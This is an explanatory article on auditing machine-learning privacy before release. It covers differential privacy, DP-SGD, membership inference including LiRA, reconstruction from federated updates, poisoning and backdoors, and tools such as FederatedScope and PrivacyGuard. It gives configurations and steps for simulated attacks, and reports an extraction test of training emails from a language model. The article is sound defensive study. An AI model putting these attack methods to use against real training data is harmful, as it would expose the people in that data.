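# Simulating privacy and poisoning attacks to audit learning systems before deployment

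## What does it mean to test a privacy claim by attacking it?

A privacy audit attacks a machine learning system to measure how much it reveals about its training data. Developers can run one before they release their system. They act as an outsider trying to learn something about a person in the data, use the best attacks they can find, and count how often those attacks work.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 2,000 patients with a rare heart disease, to predict which of them will need surgery. It wants to give the model to other hospitals, and it tells its patients that the model is private because no records are shared with it. But models tend to fit their own training records more closely than other people's, so an insurer who already has someone's details could enter them, see how confident the prediction is, and guess whether that person was in the training set. Since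 everyone in the training set has the disease, correctly guessing that someone was in it reveals their diagnosis. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses a similar example, a medical study of patients with a rare disease, to explain why membership alone can be sensitive. To test its privacy claim before release, the hospital makes these guesses itself, on patients whose membership it already knows, and scores them.

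Some institutions already test privacy by attacking models. Trusted research environments are secure facilities where researchers analyse confidential data and staff check whatever the researchers want to take out. Under HIC Services' *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, staff use tools to "interrogate" and "attack" a model trained on sensitive data, and its release is not guaranteed. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes open-source software with one part that warns researchers about risky settings before training and another that runs simulated attacks on the finished model.

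### Three kinds of privacy claim

The hospital's word "private" could mean several things, and what an attack can show depends on which.

A privacy claim could refer to a proved guarantee, usually differential privacy (DP), which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output of an algorithm. If the proof is sound and the code does what the proof assumes, the limit holds against every attacker the proof covers, including those using methods nobody has invented yet. The weak point is the code, which may not do what the proof assumes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025), a review of auditing research, cites many implementations in which bugs weakened the guarantee or broke it completely.

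A design claim describes how data move through a system, for example that they never leave the device or, in this case, the building. An engineer can check this by inspecting the system. But even if the claim is true, it doesn't establish how much a stranger could work out about the data from what does leave, such as the model.

Another privacy claim is the empirical one that known attacks fail. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide from a mostly Google team, argue that product managers, lawyers and users find this kind of claim far easier to understand than a pair of DP parameters. It also goes out of date fastest. Smith and colleagues point out that once a model is released, nobody at the research environment can control what new attacks people will try on it.

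Sales language tends to blur the differences between these claims. NIST gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that its DP software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. DP limits probabilities, and "impossible" is far too strong for most settings used in practice. Whether a model is legally anonymous is a separate question.

### Gradient updates, federated learning and DP-SGD

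A model can leak information about its training records because of how training works. A model is a long list of numbers called weights. Training starts from arbitrary weights or those of an earlier model. At each step, the computer takes a small batch of records, measures the error of the model's predictions on it (the loss), and calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction and repeats the process with another batch. This is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Each record contributes its own gradient to the steps that use it, so it leaves some trace in the weights, and an unusual record can leave a large one.

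Federated learning applies the same procedure to data in many places. A server sends the current model to the participants, which may be phones or hospitals. Each participant trains the model on its own data and returns an update, the difference between the new weights and the old. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and starts another round. The server receives only the updates it needs to improve one model and combines them straight away, a principle that Ponomareva and colleagues call data minimisation.

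Minimisation reduces what the server holds, but it doesn't put a numerical limit on what an update reveals. Participants can add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. Alternatively, the developers can add DP, but they must decide whom it protects against. If the server adds the noise, the guarantee protects against people who see the resulting models, but not against the server, which still sees the updates without noise. If every device adds enough noise for its own guarantee, nobody has to trust the server, but the model usually loses much of its accuracy.

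DP-SGD, the standard way to train with DP, changes the SGD step in two places. First the computer limits the length of each record's gradient: any gradient longer than a threshold C gets scaled down to length C. Then it adds random noise from a normal distribution, in proportion to C, to the sum. With weights θ, step size η, batch size B and noise multiplier σ, one step is

θ ← θ − η · (1/B) · [ Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + N(0, σ²C²I) ], where clip(g, C) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖).

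Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1 and one patient's very unusual record produces a gradient of length 50. Clipping reduces the gradient to length 1, and the added noise then makes it hard to tell whether the record contributed at all. Each step still leaks some information, and this leakage accumulates over training, so the developer uses an accounting method to calculate one overall guarantee from the noise level, the sampling of records and the number of steps.

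### What the guarantee leaves an attacker

Two numbers, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ), state that guarantee. Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. An algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. If ε and δ were both zero, the output would be equally likely with or without the record, and a model that satisfied this for every record could learn nothing from its data. δ is a small allowance for cases outside the ε limit. Developers usually set δ below one divided by the number of records, which is 0.0005 for the hospital.

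How well a privacy guarantee protects a person depends on what counts as a record. If each hospital admission is a record, a patient with two admissions has weaker protection than the published ε implies. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a person with two user accounts might have an effective ε of 2 instead of 1. They recommend guarantees that cover everything one user contributed.

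An attacker who guesses membership can be wrong in two ways. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members whom the attacker labels as members, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members whom the attacker labels correctly. The members whom the attacker misses are the false negatives. The definition of DP limits these rates directly. Let S be the set of all outputs on which the attacker would answer "member". With the patient's record in the data, the probability of landing in S is the TPR. Without the record, it is the FPR. Putting both into the inequality gives

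TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

*That which we call private* (2019) states that differential privacy (DP) limits how low an attacker's false positive and false negative rates can be together. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) showed the converse, that an algorithm satisfies DP if every attacker faces these limits. An attack can test a DP guarantee because the guarantee is equivalent to these limits.

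Setting ε = 1 strongly limits an attacker. If we leave out δ because it is so small, an attacker with a 1% FPR can have a TPR of at most about 2.7%, since e^ε is about 2.72. For example, if 1,000 models are trained without a certain patient and 1,000 with that patient, an attacker who wrongly answers "member" for 10 of the first group can expect to correctly answer "member" for at most about 27 of the second.

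At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 2,981%, which is no constraint because a rate can't exceed 100%. (The swapped inequality does set a ceiling, of 99.97%.) The bound becomes restrictive only for attackers who almost never make a false accusation. At an FPR of 0.01%, for example, it caps the TPR at about 30%.

The same factor limits how much an attack can change the insurer's belief. Suppose the insurer initially puts the chance that a certain customer was in the training set at 0.1%, and the attack comes back positive. The insurer's estimate can then rise to at most about 0.27% at ε = 1 and 75% at ε = 8.

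Developers publish an ε as high as 8 mostly because smaller values reduce accuracy. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) cite results from 2022 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. The best private model reached 60% accuracy at ε near 1, and getting past 80% took an ε of about 8. Models trained without privacy exceed 99%. Modi, Balaji and colleagues call the worst-case meaning of such an ε "dubious". Ponomareva and colleagues class values up to 1 as strong and values up to 10 as reasonable, but elsewhere in the same guide they describe ε = 10 as "formally almost vacuous". They argue that such a model may still protect people well in practice, because real attackers are weaker than the ones in the proof. That argument depends on evidence about real attackers, which a developer would get from an audit.

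### The attacks

In membership inference, the attacker tries to decide whether a given record was in the training data. The simplest attack checks whether the model's loss on the record is unusually low. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) contrasts an attacker who wants almost no false positives, so that the few hits are certain enough to act on, with one who wants to catch every member and accepts many false positives. The insurer is probably the first kind. Auditors therefore look at the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, because average accuracy can look harmless even when the attacker can identify a handful of patients with near certainty.

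Reconstruction means recovering the content of training records, either from the finished model or from updates sent during training. It is often worse for the patient than membership inference, but it is a less sensitive test. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that a membership attacker has to get only one bit right, whether a record was in the training set, while reconstruction usually requires getting many bits right. Anyone who can rebuild a record from a model can also infer that the record was in the training set, but a model can resist reconstruction and still reveal who was in the data.

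Poisoning means inserting or altering training data or model updates to change what the system learns or reveals. Federated learning is especially vulnerable because participants compute their own updates. NIST describes compromised participants who send malicious updates that lower the shared model's accuracy or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misclassify any input containing it. An attacker can also poison training to make the model reveal more about other people's records.

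Auditors use the same power when they insert canaries, which are records they make or choose and place in the training data so that they can look for traces of them later. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes the common procedure, in which the auditor prepares a set of canaries, inserts a random subset, trains the model and then tries to tell which ones were inserted. The hospital could invent patients with implausible combinations of symptoms and toss a coin for each one to decide whether to add it. It would know which canaries it had added, and the attack would not target any real patient.

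### Threat models

An attack result means little without its threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker can see, knows and can change.

An attacker may see only the model's answers to questions, only the final weights, or every update made during training. The standard proof for DP-SGD covers an attacker who sees every intermediate model. Annamalai and colleagues explain that this assumption is partly for convenience, because researchers do not know in general how to prove tighter guarantees for an attacker who sees only the final model. The hospital releases only the final model, so the proof covers a stronger attacker than the hospital will face. A federated system does not have this extra margin against its own server or participants, because it trains by sending intermediate results between them.

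Differential privacy allows for an attacker who holds every record in the dataset except the one in question. Auditors can get close to this because they own the data. In the worst-case membership test that Smith and colleagues built, the attacker learns from the model's outputs on the researcher's actual records, each labelled as training or test data. No outsider would have those labels. The test is meant to estimate how bad attacks that do not exist yet could be.

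An auditor may be able to change nothing, add one record, or write the whole dataset. An intermediate option, specific to audits of DP-SGD, is to insert a gradient of the auditor's choice at each step instead of adding a record. The privacy proof covers this too. A hospital that computes its own gradients can prevent outsiders from inserting theirs, and Modi and colleagues note that developers can often enforce a weaker threat model in this way.

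Modi and colleagues complain that the literature uses "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. *Beyond Membership* (2025) uses "white-box" for attackers who can access the intermediate models. Its "hidden-state" attackers see only the final model but may still interfere during training, and its "black-box" attackers can only insert canaries at the start and observe how the final model responds to them. Each label therefore covers both what the attacker can see and what the attacker can change. In other fields, "black-box" means only that the attacker can query the model but cannot inspect its internals. It is safer to ask what the attacker in an audit saw, knew and could change than to rely on these labels.

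### What a success or a failure shows

Suppose the hospital claims ε = 1, which limits any attack to a TPR of 2.7% at an FPR of 1%. If its auditors reach a TPR of 20% at that FPR, over enough trials to rule out luck, the claim is false, however convincing the proof looked, because no attack can beat the bound if the guarantee holds. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) add in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* that testing outputs alone does not locate the fault, which may lie in how the data was prepared, in the noise or somewhere else.

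The same 20% would not refute a claim of ε = 8. The hospital's guarantee would then be true, even though an attacker could identify one member in five at that error rate. The attack also has to match the terms of the guarantee. If it exploits a patient's five admissions together, it does not refute a guarantee about single admissions. And if somebody rebuilds a record from a federated update, the statement that the data never left the device is still literally true, but it no longer offers the reassurance people took from it.

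If the auditors' attack instead fails, with a TPR of only 1.5% at the same FPR, the result is equally consistent with a true ε of 1, a true ε of 8, or a model with no protection that was tested with a poor attack. The true ε depends on the worst case over all pairs of neighbouring datasets and all possible tests, but an auditor tries only a few of each. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) therefore describes empirical attacks as giving only a lower bound on leakage. Modi and colleagues call their measured bound a "moving target" because new attacks can only raise it.

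When an auditor fails to refute a privacy guarantee, the audit's confidence level, for instance 95%, covers chance error in the measured rates of the attack that the auditor ran. It doesn't cover attacks that the auditor never ran. Annamalai and colleagues therefore go too far, on its own, with the statement that programmers and clients "can be assured" at that level of confidence that the implementation satisfies the guarantee. But they also ask that an audit be tight, meaning that its estimate is close to the true leakage. They consider an audit not much use for finding bugs if it would also pass an implementation that leaks twice its stated limit. They report that auditors have so far made audits tight, efficient and faithful to the unmodified system together only for simple algorithms, and not for DP-SGD.

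## How does a training platform simulate an attacker?

Attacking a live federated system would put real participants' data at risk, so developers simulate the whole federation on their own machines and give one simulated participant an attacker's instructions. Suppose the hospital now wants to train its model jointly with nine other hospitals. Each would send updates to a server run by an outside company, and the hospital wants to know what that company could learn from them. It could simulate this arrangement in FederatedScope, a federated learning platform from the Chinese company Alibaba. *FederatedScope* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents simulated attacks as a way for users to check how well their systems protect privacy, and criticizes most other platforms for leaving them out.

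### One attack from start to finish

The developer first gets training to work without an attacker. In FederatedScope, this means writing a configuration file that lists settings such as the dataset, the model and the number of rounds. The worked example in *Privacy Attacks*, a page of FederatedScope's documentation, uses FEMNIST, a public collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer, so each writer's characters can serve as one participant's data. The platform has a standalone mode for simulations. In this mode, according to the project's own description, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, a single device simulates the server and all the participants, keeps their data separate and passes models between them as messages.

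The developer then adds a few lines to the same file:

```
attack:
  attack_method: DLG
  max_ite: 500
  reconstruct_lr: 0.1
```

DLG stands for Deep Leakage from Gradients, a method that searches for training data that would have produced the update the attacker received. The other two lines stop the search after 500 steps and set the size of each step. Choosing DLG also makes the server the attacker, because the platform replaces its ordinary server with one that runs the attack. If the attacker is a participant instead, the developer adds a line with that participant's number.

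Next, the developer specifies what the attacker is assumed to know in advance. For DLG, this is the shape of the data (greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels), the number of classes and the format of the labels. The example sets the number of classes to 36, although Xie and colleagues count 62 in FEMNIST. Auditors should check such settings, because an attack with the wrong prior knowledge can fail even if the system doesn't protect privacy. During training, the attacker also learns each update and the number of records used to compute it. FederatedScope's *Attack Module References* lists further inputs to the reconstruction code, including the loss function and the training method. The company running the hospitals' server would probably know all of this because it coordinates the training, but someone who only intercepted an update might not.

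The developer now runs the usual training command with the modified file. When the targeted participant sends an update, the server starts its search, and the platform saves the recovered images in the output folder. The documentation shows the images from rounds 31 and 32. The auditor compares them with the participant's real images, which a real attacker couldn't do.

### Making the server or a client the attacker

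Xie and colleagues built FederatedScope so that each participant has its own list of events and responses to them. When a client receives a model, for instance, it trains on its own data and returns an update. A developer can therefore turn one participant into an attacker by rewriting its responses, without changing the others. Many other federated learning libraries describe training as a single sequence of steps for all participants.

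To turn the server into an attacker, the developer writes a new version of the function that runs when an update arrives. The documentation gives the code for a property inference attack, which tries to find out something about a participant's data that the model was never meant to predict, such as the ages of people in photographs labelled only for whether they wear glasses. The new function works as follows:

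1. It saves each update along with the round and the sender.
2. It uses the current shared model and some auxiliary data to produce practice examples, whose properties the attacker knows.
3. It passes the update on for averaging as usual.
4. After the last round, it trains a classifier on the practice examples, applies it to the saved updates and prints its guesses.

The other participants receive exactly the models they would have received from an honest server.

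To simulate a malicious client, a developer changes the client's local training. FederatedScope lets developers attach hooks, which are extra functions that the training code calls at named points, such as the start of local training or of each batch. In the documentation's example, a client uses hooks to train a generative network to imitate the class of data that the attack is meant to reveal. One hook generates the imitations before each batch, and another adds their loss to the loss on the client's real data. The rest of the client's training code stays the same. If the attack continues after training ends, the developer also rewrites the function that the client runs at that point.

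The property inference server is a passive attacker, which follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives. An active attacker interferes, for example by sending a manipulated update that makes other participants reveal more. According to FederatedScope's documentation, passive attacks are very hard to detect, while extra checks on the messages are more likely to catch active ones. But the documentation's labels aren't always reliable. It lists the generative-network attack as passive, even though the client affects the shared model by deliberately mislabelling its imitations and training on them.

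During an audit, a developer can run a passive attack on the updates from a real training run without affecting the resulting model. An active attack may damage the model, so it needs a separate run.

*FedSecurity* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2023) divides attackers differently, treating active ones as security risks and passive ones as privacy threats. This division is too simple for a privacy audit, because FederatedScope's own membership inference attack is active. In that attack, a client alters the model so that another participant's update will show whether that participant holds a certain record. An auditor who tested only passive attackers would miss it.

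### How other tools divide the work

FedSecurity is an add-on to FedML, a federated learning library. It has one component for attacks, FedAttacker, and another for defences, FedDefender, and the developer can switch each on or off in the configuration file. For example, one client can send random weights while the server uses m-Krum, a defence that scores the clients' models and averages only the m that look most trustworthy. The developer can also test the attack or the defence on its own.

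In Han and colleagues' experiments, defences could lower the model's accuracy even when every client was honest. m-Krum coped well with random weights on the standard image task, but a language model trained on Shakespeare with m-Krum failed to learn. Han and colleagues also say that FederatedScope has no defences, but Xie and colleagues describe using Krum, which m-Krum extends, in their platform.

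FedAttacker poisons a client's data just before the client trains, but poisons its model only after the model reaches the server, where the attack code can also read every other client's model. This makes attacks easier to program, though it can give a simulated malicious client information that a real one wouldn't have. Xie and colleagues put the malicious behaviour in the client itself, which is closer to what a real participant could do.

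Meta's PrivacyGuard, released in October 2025, works mainly on models that have already been trained. It separates the attack from the analysis of its results (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025). An attack produces a file of scores in a standard format, such as one score per record for how likely that record is to have been in the training data. Other code then computes statistics from the scores. An auditor can therefore try a different error threshold without repeating the attack, which may require training several models.

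PrivacyGuard also covers extraction, in which an attacker gets a language model to repeat its training text. In one test, Melis and colleagues gave Pythia-12B, an open language model, the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of 10,000 emails from the company Enron and checked whether it produced the next 50. When the model always chose its most likely next token, its output contained the true continuation for 4.9% of the emails.

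Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so a user who asks repeatedly has more chances to get a given text. PrivacyGuard calculates the probability p of getting the exact text in one attempt, then the probability of getting it at least once in n attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, 69 attempts give a better than even chance. With the model choosing randomly among the 40 most likely tokens, 6.8% of the emails had a p above 1%, but only 1.4% had one above 50%.

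Privacy Meter, from a research group at the National University of Singapore, focuses on membership inference. According to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *privacy-meter*, it can also test for leakage about records that resemble a training record and estimate what share of a given dataset went into training. It trains its own models, or loads existing ones if the auditor puts the files in its format. An early version, *ML Privacy Meter*, could use a model's gradients and hidden-layer outputs as well as its predictions and loss.

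| Tool | Attacks covered | Access assumed | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FederatedScope | Membership and property inference; recovery of typical class examples, records and labels; backdoors | The server reads each client's updates, or a client takes part in training | Recovered images, plots of loss, printed guesses |
| FedSecurity | Poisoning of data and models; reconstruction | Attack code at the server reads and changes clients' models; it can also change their data | Mostly the accuracy of the shared model |
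| PrivacyGuard | Membership and label inference; extraction and reconstruction of text | A trained model's outputs and known members; shadow models for the stronger attacks | AUC (explained below), accuracy, empirical epsilon, extraction rates |
| Privacy Meter | Membership of records and of near neighbours; share of a dataset used | Target and reference models, with known members | Curves of true against false positive rates, tables of averages, lower bounds on ε |

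The hospital would need more than one of these tools. FederatedScope could show what the server's operator might recover from the hospital's updates, but PrivacyGuard or Privacy Meter would be better for measuring what the final model reveals to an insurer.

### Are the tools still maintained?

Abandoned tools are a problem for auditors because they don't add new attacks as those appear, and their code tends to stop working as the libraries it depends on change. FederatedScope looks dormant. Its last release was in April 2023, and when Ecosyste.ms checked in May 2025, the code hadn't changed since August 2024. Privacy Meter's last recorded change was around April 2025, as of Ecosyste.ms's last check that September. Either project could have been updated since those checks.

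FedSecurity is part of FedML, which belongs to a company now called TensorOpera. The company presents itself mainly as a cloud service for generative AI. FedML's code last changed on 28 October 2025, and pt-edge, another software index, still listed that date in April 2026.

PrivacyGuard is the newest of the four. Its developers call it "reliable and well supported" in the *PrivacyGuard* listing on PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python packages, but it is only at version 0.0.2. On this evidence, a team that adopts any of these tools in 2026 should expect to do some of the maintenance itself.

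### What a built-in attacker gains

An attack that runs inside the training platform can use the same code, data and settings as the real training. If the hospital's engineers wrote a separate imitation of the system to attack, they might leave out the feature that causes a leak. In FederatedScope, they can keep the configuration they plan to use and add the attack to it. After each change, such as raising the number of local training steps or removing the noise, they can repeat the attack from the same random starting point and see whether more data leaks.

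However, attack code that depends on a platform's internals can break when the platform changes. Researchers at the University of Zurich had this problem with Nebula, a platform for simulating federated learning with or without a central server. *Feature Integration for an Open-source Decentralized Federated Learning Platform* (Näscher and Rozek, 2025) describes the integration of four earlier student projects, which included poisoning attacks and a privacy auditing component. The students had written them for different versions of Nebula's predecessor, and the platform had changed so quickly that nobody could merge their code into its latest version. Näscher and Rozek had to redesign and reimplement the projects.

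### What the simulation leaves out

Simulated federations are often small. FedSecurity's experiments use 10 clients by default, one of them malicious. Han and colleagues defend this as realistic for federations of businesses, which typically have fewer than 10 members. They also ran tests with 100 clients and with 70 real devices. Ten clients would be right for the hospitals, but not for a keyboard app with millions of users. An outsider who sees only the shared model has an easier task when each participant contributes a tenth of the average rather than a millionth. The number of clients matters much less for a server that reads every update separately.

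The data are usually public and simple. FEMNIST has images of 784 pixels each and no extra properties to infer, so FederatedScope demonstrates property inference on made-up records with five random features. The hospital can't learn much about patient records from either dataset. It could use its own data instead, but it doesn't have the other hospitals' records. If it divided its 2,000 patients among ten simulated hospitals, each would have only 200, and they would probably resemble each other more than real hospitals do.

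The simulated updates may also have less protection than the real ones. FederatedScope's reconstruction example attacks ordinary averaging, where the server can read each participant's update. If the ten hospitals used secure aggregation, the company would see only the sum of their updates, and the example would overstate what it could recover. The platform includes a secret-sharing mechanism, which splits messages into pieces before sending them. The auditors would have to turn on whatever protection the real system will use, then check what the simulated server can still read.

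Finally, the auditor chooses the attacker from a list of options. In Nebula, the user selects the malicious nodes in a graphical interface, along with an attack such as label flipping, which gives training records the wrong labels. Bellet (2025) warns in lecture slides that although known membership attacks may be enough for a "best effort" assessment, for example under the EU's data protection law, stronger attacks could exist.

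A simulation can overstate an attacker's power by providing unprotected updates that a real attacker would never see, and understate it by using only methods that are several years old. The same simulation can make both errors, and the auditor can't assume that they cancel out.

### Demonstrations and measurements

Xie and colleagues tested FederatedScope's reconstruction attack on clients that add random noise to their updates and on clients that don't. The attack recovered readable digits from the clients without noise but nothing meaningful from the others. The noise also lowered the shared model's accuracy, from 84% when no clients added it to 65% when all of them did.

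The legible digits show that the attack works, and even one would refute a claim that updates reveal nothing about the data. But a few pictures don't show how often the attack succeeds or which records are most exposed. The unreadable pictures show only that this attack failed on those updates. They don't establish a DP guarantee, which Xie and colleagues note still requires users to choose the noise distribution and decide how to allocate the privacy budget.

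FederatedScope's membership inference example has a similar limitation. It plots how the loss on a target record changes after the attacker interferes. A sharp drop suggests that another participant has the record, but the plot for one record doesn't show how often the loss would drop just as sharply for a record that nobody has. To measure this, the hospital would have to fix a threshold in advance, repeat the attack many times with and without the record, and count the false positives and false negatives. Even if ten runs without the record produced no false positives, the actual rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

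PrivacyGuard measures how often such attacks succeed. Melis and colleagues trained eight models on random halves of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, then attacked one of them, using the other seven as shadow models. They report the AUC, which is the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The stronger version of the attack reached 0.61, and a version that needs less computation reached 0.53. Since averages can hide a few highly exposed people, PrivacyGuard also calculates an empirical epsilon from the true and false positive rates at particular thresholds.

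But one of PrivacyGuard's ways of calculating epsilon resamples the attack's scores many times to get a 95% confidence interval for epsilon at each threshold, then reports the highest upper end of any interval. An auditor who wants to show that a system leaks *at least* a certain amount needs the lower end instead.

The gap can be large. For another attack on CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues give an interval from −0.75 to 1.76 at the threshold where the attack catches 1% of members. The lower end is below zero, so it gives no evidence against any guarantee, even though the upper end would seem to refute a claim of ε = 1. The same attack's AUC was 0.57, with a narrow interval well above 0.5, so the model does leak, but the test had too few cases at that threshold to measure how much.

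## How well can simulated attackers tell whose data was used?

The best membership attacks can tell with near certainty that a few people's data was used, while doing little better than guessing for most others. A weak attack can miss those few people entirely.

*A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) traces membership attacks to work from 2008 on medical studies, before they were used on machine learning. It describes the attacker's task as choosing between two hypotheses: the record was in the data, or it is a random record from the same population.

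### From a loss threshold to a test for each record

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and kept another 25,000 as non-members. They then tried the simple loss attack, which labels a photograph a member if the classifier's loss on it is below a threshold. The attack was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

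This attack can rule people out of the training data, but it can't confirm that anyone was in it, even though that result sounds like a moderate leak. Among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attack should be most certain of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right that they were non-members. The insurer would need confirmation of membership to learn that a customer has the heart disease.

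The attack fails because some records are easy to predict. A patient with textbook symptoms gets a low loss whether or not the model trained on her record, so using a single loss threshold for everyone produces false positives for such patients when their records were not in the training data.

Attackers can correct for this with shadow models. They train their own models on similar data, knowing which records went into each, and learn how membership shows. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, does this separately for every record:

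1. The attacker trains many shadow models, each on a random half of the available data, so that about half of them have seen any given record.
2. For one record, the attacker notes the probability p that each shadow model gives to the correct answer, and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. The attacker fits one normal curve to the values from models trained with the record, and another to the values from models trained without it.
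4. The attacker queries the target model on the record and computes the height of the "with" curve at the resulting value, divided by the height of the "without" curve.

If v is the target model's value, and m and s² are the mean and variance of each curve, the ratio is

Λ = N(v; m_in, s²_in) / N(v; m_out, s²_out).

The attacker answers "member" when Λ exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test on the same value identifies more members at the same false positive rate, provided the two curves are accurate.

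Suppose the hospital's model gives a probability of 97% to the correct answer for each of two patients. The first is a typical case, and shadow models give her about 97% whether or not they were trained on her record. The ratio is about 1, so the attacker learns almost nothing. The second patient has unusual symptoms. Shadow models give him about 73% on average if they weren't trained on his record and 95% if they were. On the converted scale, those averages are about 1 and 3, and the hospital's 97% is about 3.5. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is about 20. An insurer who had thought there was a 50% chance that his record was used would now be about 95% sure that it was.

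LiRA takes a lot of computation because it requires training many models. Carlini and colleagues mostly used 256, though each CIFAR-10 model took only six minutes to train and the same models were reused for every record. They also tested an offline version, in which the attacker trains only models that have not seen the record, then estimates how unlikely the target model's confidence would be if the record were not in its training data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this version caught at most 20% fewer members than the full attack.

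### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with older attacks on CIFAR-10. The accuracy column gives the share of correct answers on an equal mix of members and non-members.

| Attack | Accuracy | Members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| One classifier trained on shadow models' outputs | 59.6% | 0.3% |
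| A separate loss threshold for each record | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Confident guesses only about outliers | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Apart from LiRA, the attacks with the highest accuracy are the worst at identifying members confidently. The outlier attack makes no confident guesses about most people, so its accuracy is close to 50%, but it is right more often when it does identify someone as a member.

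Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks in an extreme case. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first would hurt anyone.

False positives matter even more when members are rare. If an insurer checks 10,000 customers, of whom 100 were in the training data, an attack with a 5% false positive rate wrongly flags 495 people. Even if it catches all 100 members, five out of six flagged customers are not members. At a 0.1% false positive rate, LiRA would flag only about 18 customers, 8 of whom would be members.

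### How training and thresholds change the result

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that tests like these exaggerate the danger. When they trained CIFAR-10 models in the usual way for such experiments, the average loss on new photographs was 71 times the loss on training photographs. The models were about 94% accurate on new photographs, so accuracy alone would not have revealed how overconfident they were about the training photographs.

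They then added standard precautions against overfitting, such as altering the training images at random and switching off parts of the network during training. The loss ratio fell to 1.9 and accuracy stayed the same. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA's true positive rate fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. When they started instead from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the true positive rate fell to 0.5% and accuracy rose to 97%.

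Real attackers also have trouble choosing a threshold. Auditors can set it from the target model's scores on records whose membership they know. An outsider has to take one from shadow models, and it may not work on the target model. With the precautions in place, thresholds meant to give a false positive rate of 0.001% gave 0.033% on average. At those thresholds, if 1% of the candidates were members, an average of only 67% of the flagged records were members. The flagged records also changed considerably when Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the procedure with new random seeds, although the ranking of records by risk was more stable.

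These results matter most to an auditor who wants to predict what an outsider would achieve. An auditor looking for the worst case has good reason to use the better threshold, since an attacker might choose it by luck. An insurer may well act on a 67% chance that a customer has heart disease, and Jebreel and Sánchez accept that such precision can still leave a privacy risk.

### Risks to individual patients

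The rates so far pool all the records in a dataset. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) measured the risk to each patient separately. The study used seven clinical datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of skin images, retinal images, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. The smallest had 16,523 images, and the largest had 418,007 records from 201,213 patients.

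For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. All of a patient's records went in together or stayed out together. This gave them about 100 models trained with any given record and 100 without it, and they calculated how well an attacker could tell the two groups apart from their confidence on that record. Under LiRA's assumption of normal curves, the AUC for one record is

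AUC = Φ( (m_in − m_out) / √(s²_in + s²_out) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the patient with unusual symptoms in the example above, this gives 0.92. Knolle and colleagues scored each patient by their most exposed record, because identifying one record is enough to show that the patient was in the data. Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result a little. But with 200 models, the standard error for a record that doesn't leak is only about 0.04, so chance can't explain scores near 1.

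When Knolle and colleagues pooled results across patients, the attack did little better than guessing. Yet every dataset contained a small group of highly exposed patients, some of whom an attacker could identify almost perfectly. Careless training doesn't explain the finding, because the researchers took precautions against overfitting and their models' diagnostic performance was close to published results. They conclude that audits should report risk for each person. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting true positive rates at very low false positive rates, but even these, when pooled, don't show how exposed a particular patient is.

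The number of exposed patients rose steeply with larger models and larger images. The skin image dataset doesn't identify patients, so each image counted as one patient. With the smallest network, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more. With a larger one, about 1 in 10,000 did, which in this dataset means one or two images. The share rose to 1 in 1,000 with a vision transformer, which is larger still, and to 1 in 10 with the same transformer on images twice as wide and high.

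Network size can't explain that last, hundredfold jump, because only the images changed. Knolle and colleagues also kept the training settings they had chosen for the small network, so some of the increase may come from settings that didn't suit the larger ones. Jebreel and Sánchez found that pre-training reduced leakage, but Knolle and colleagues had pre-trained the worst-leaking transformer on more than 14 million ordinary images, so a developer can't assume that pre-training will protect everyone.

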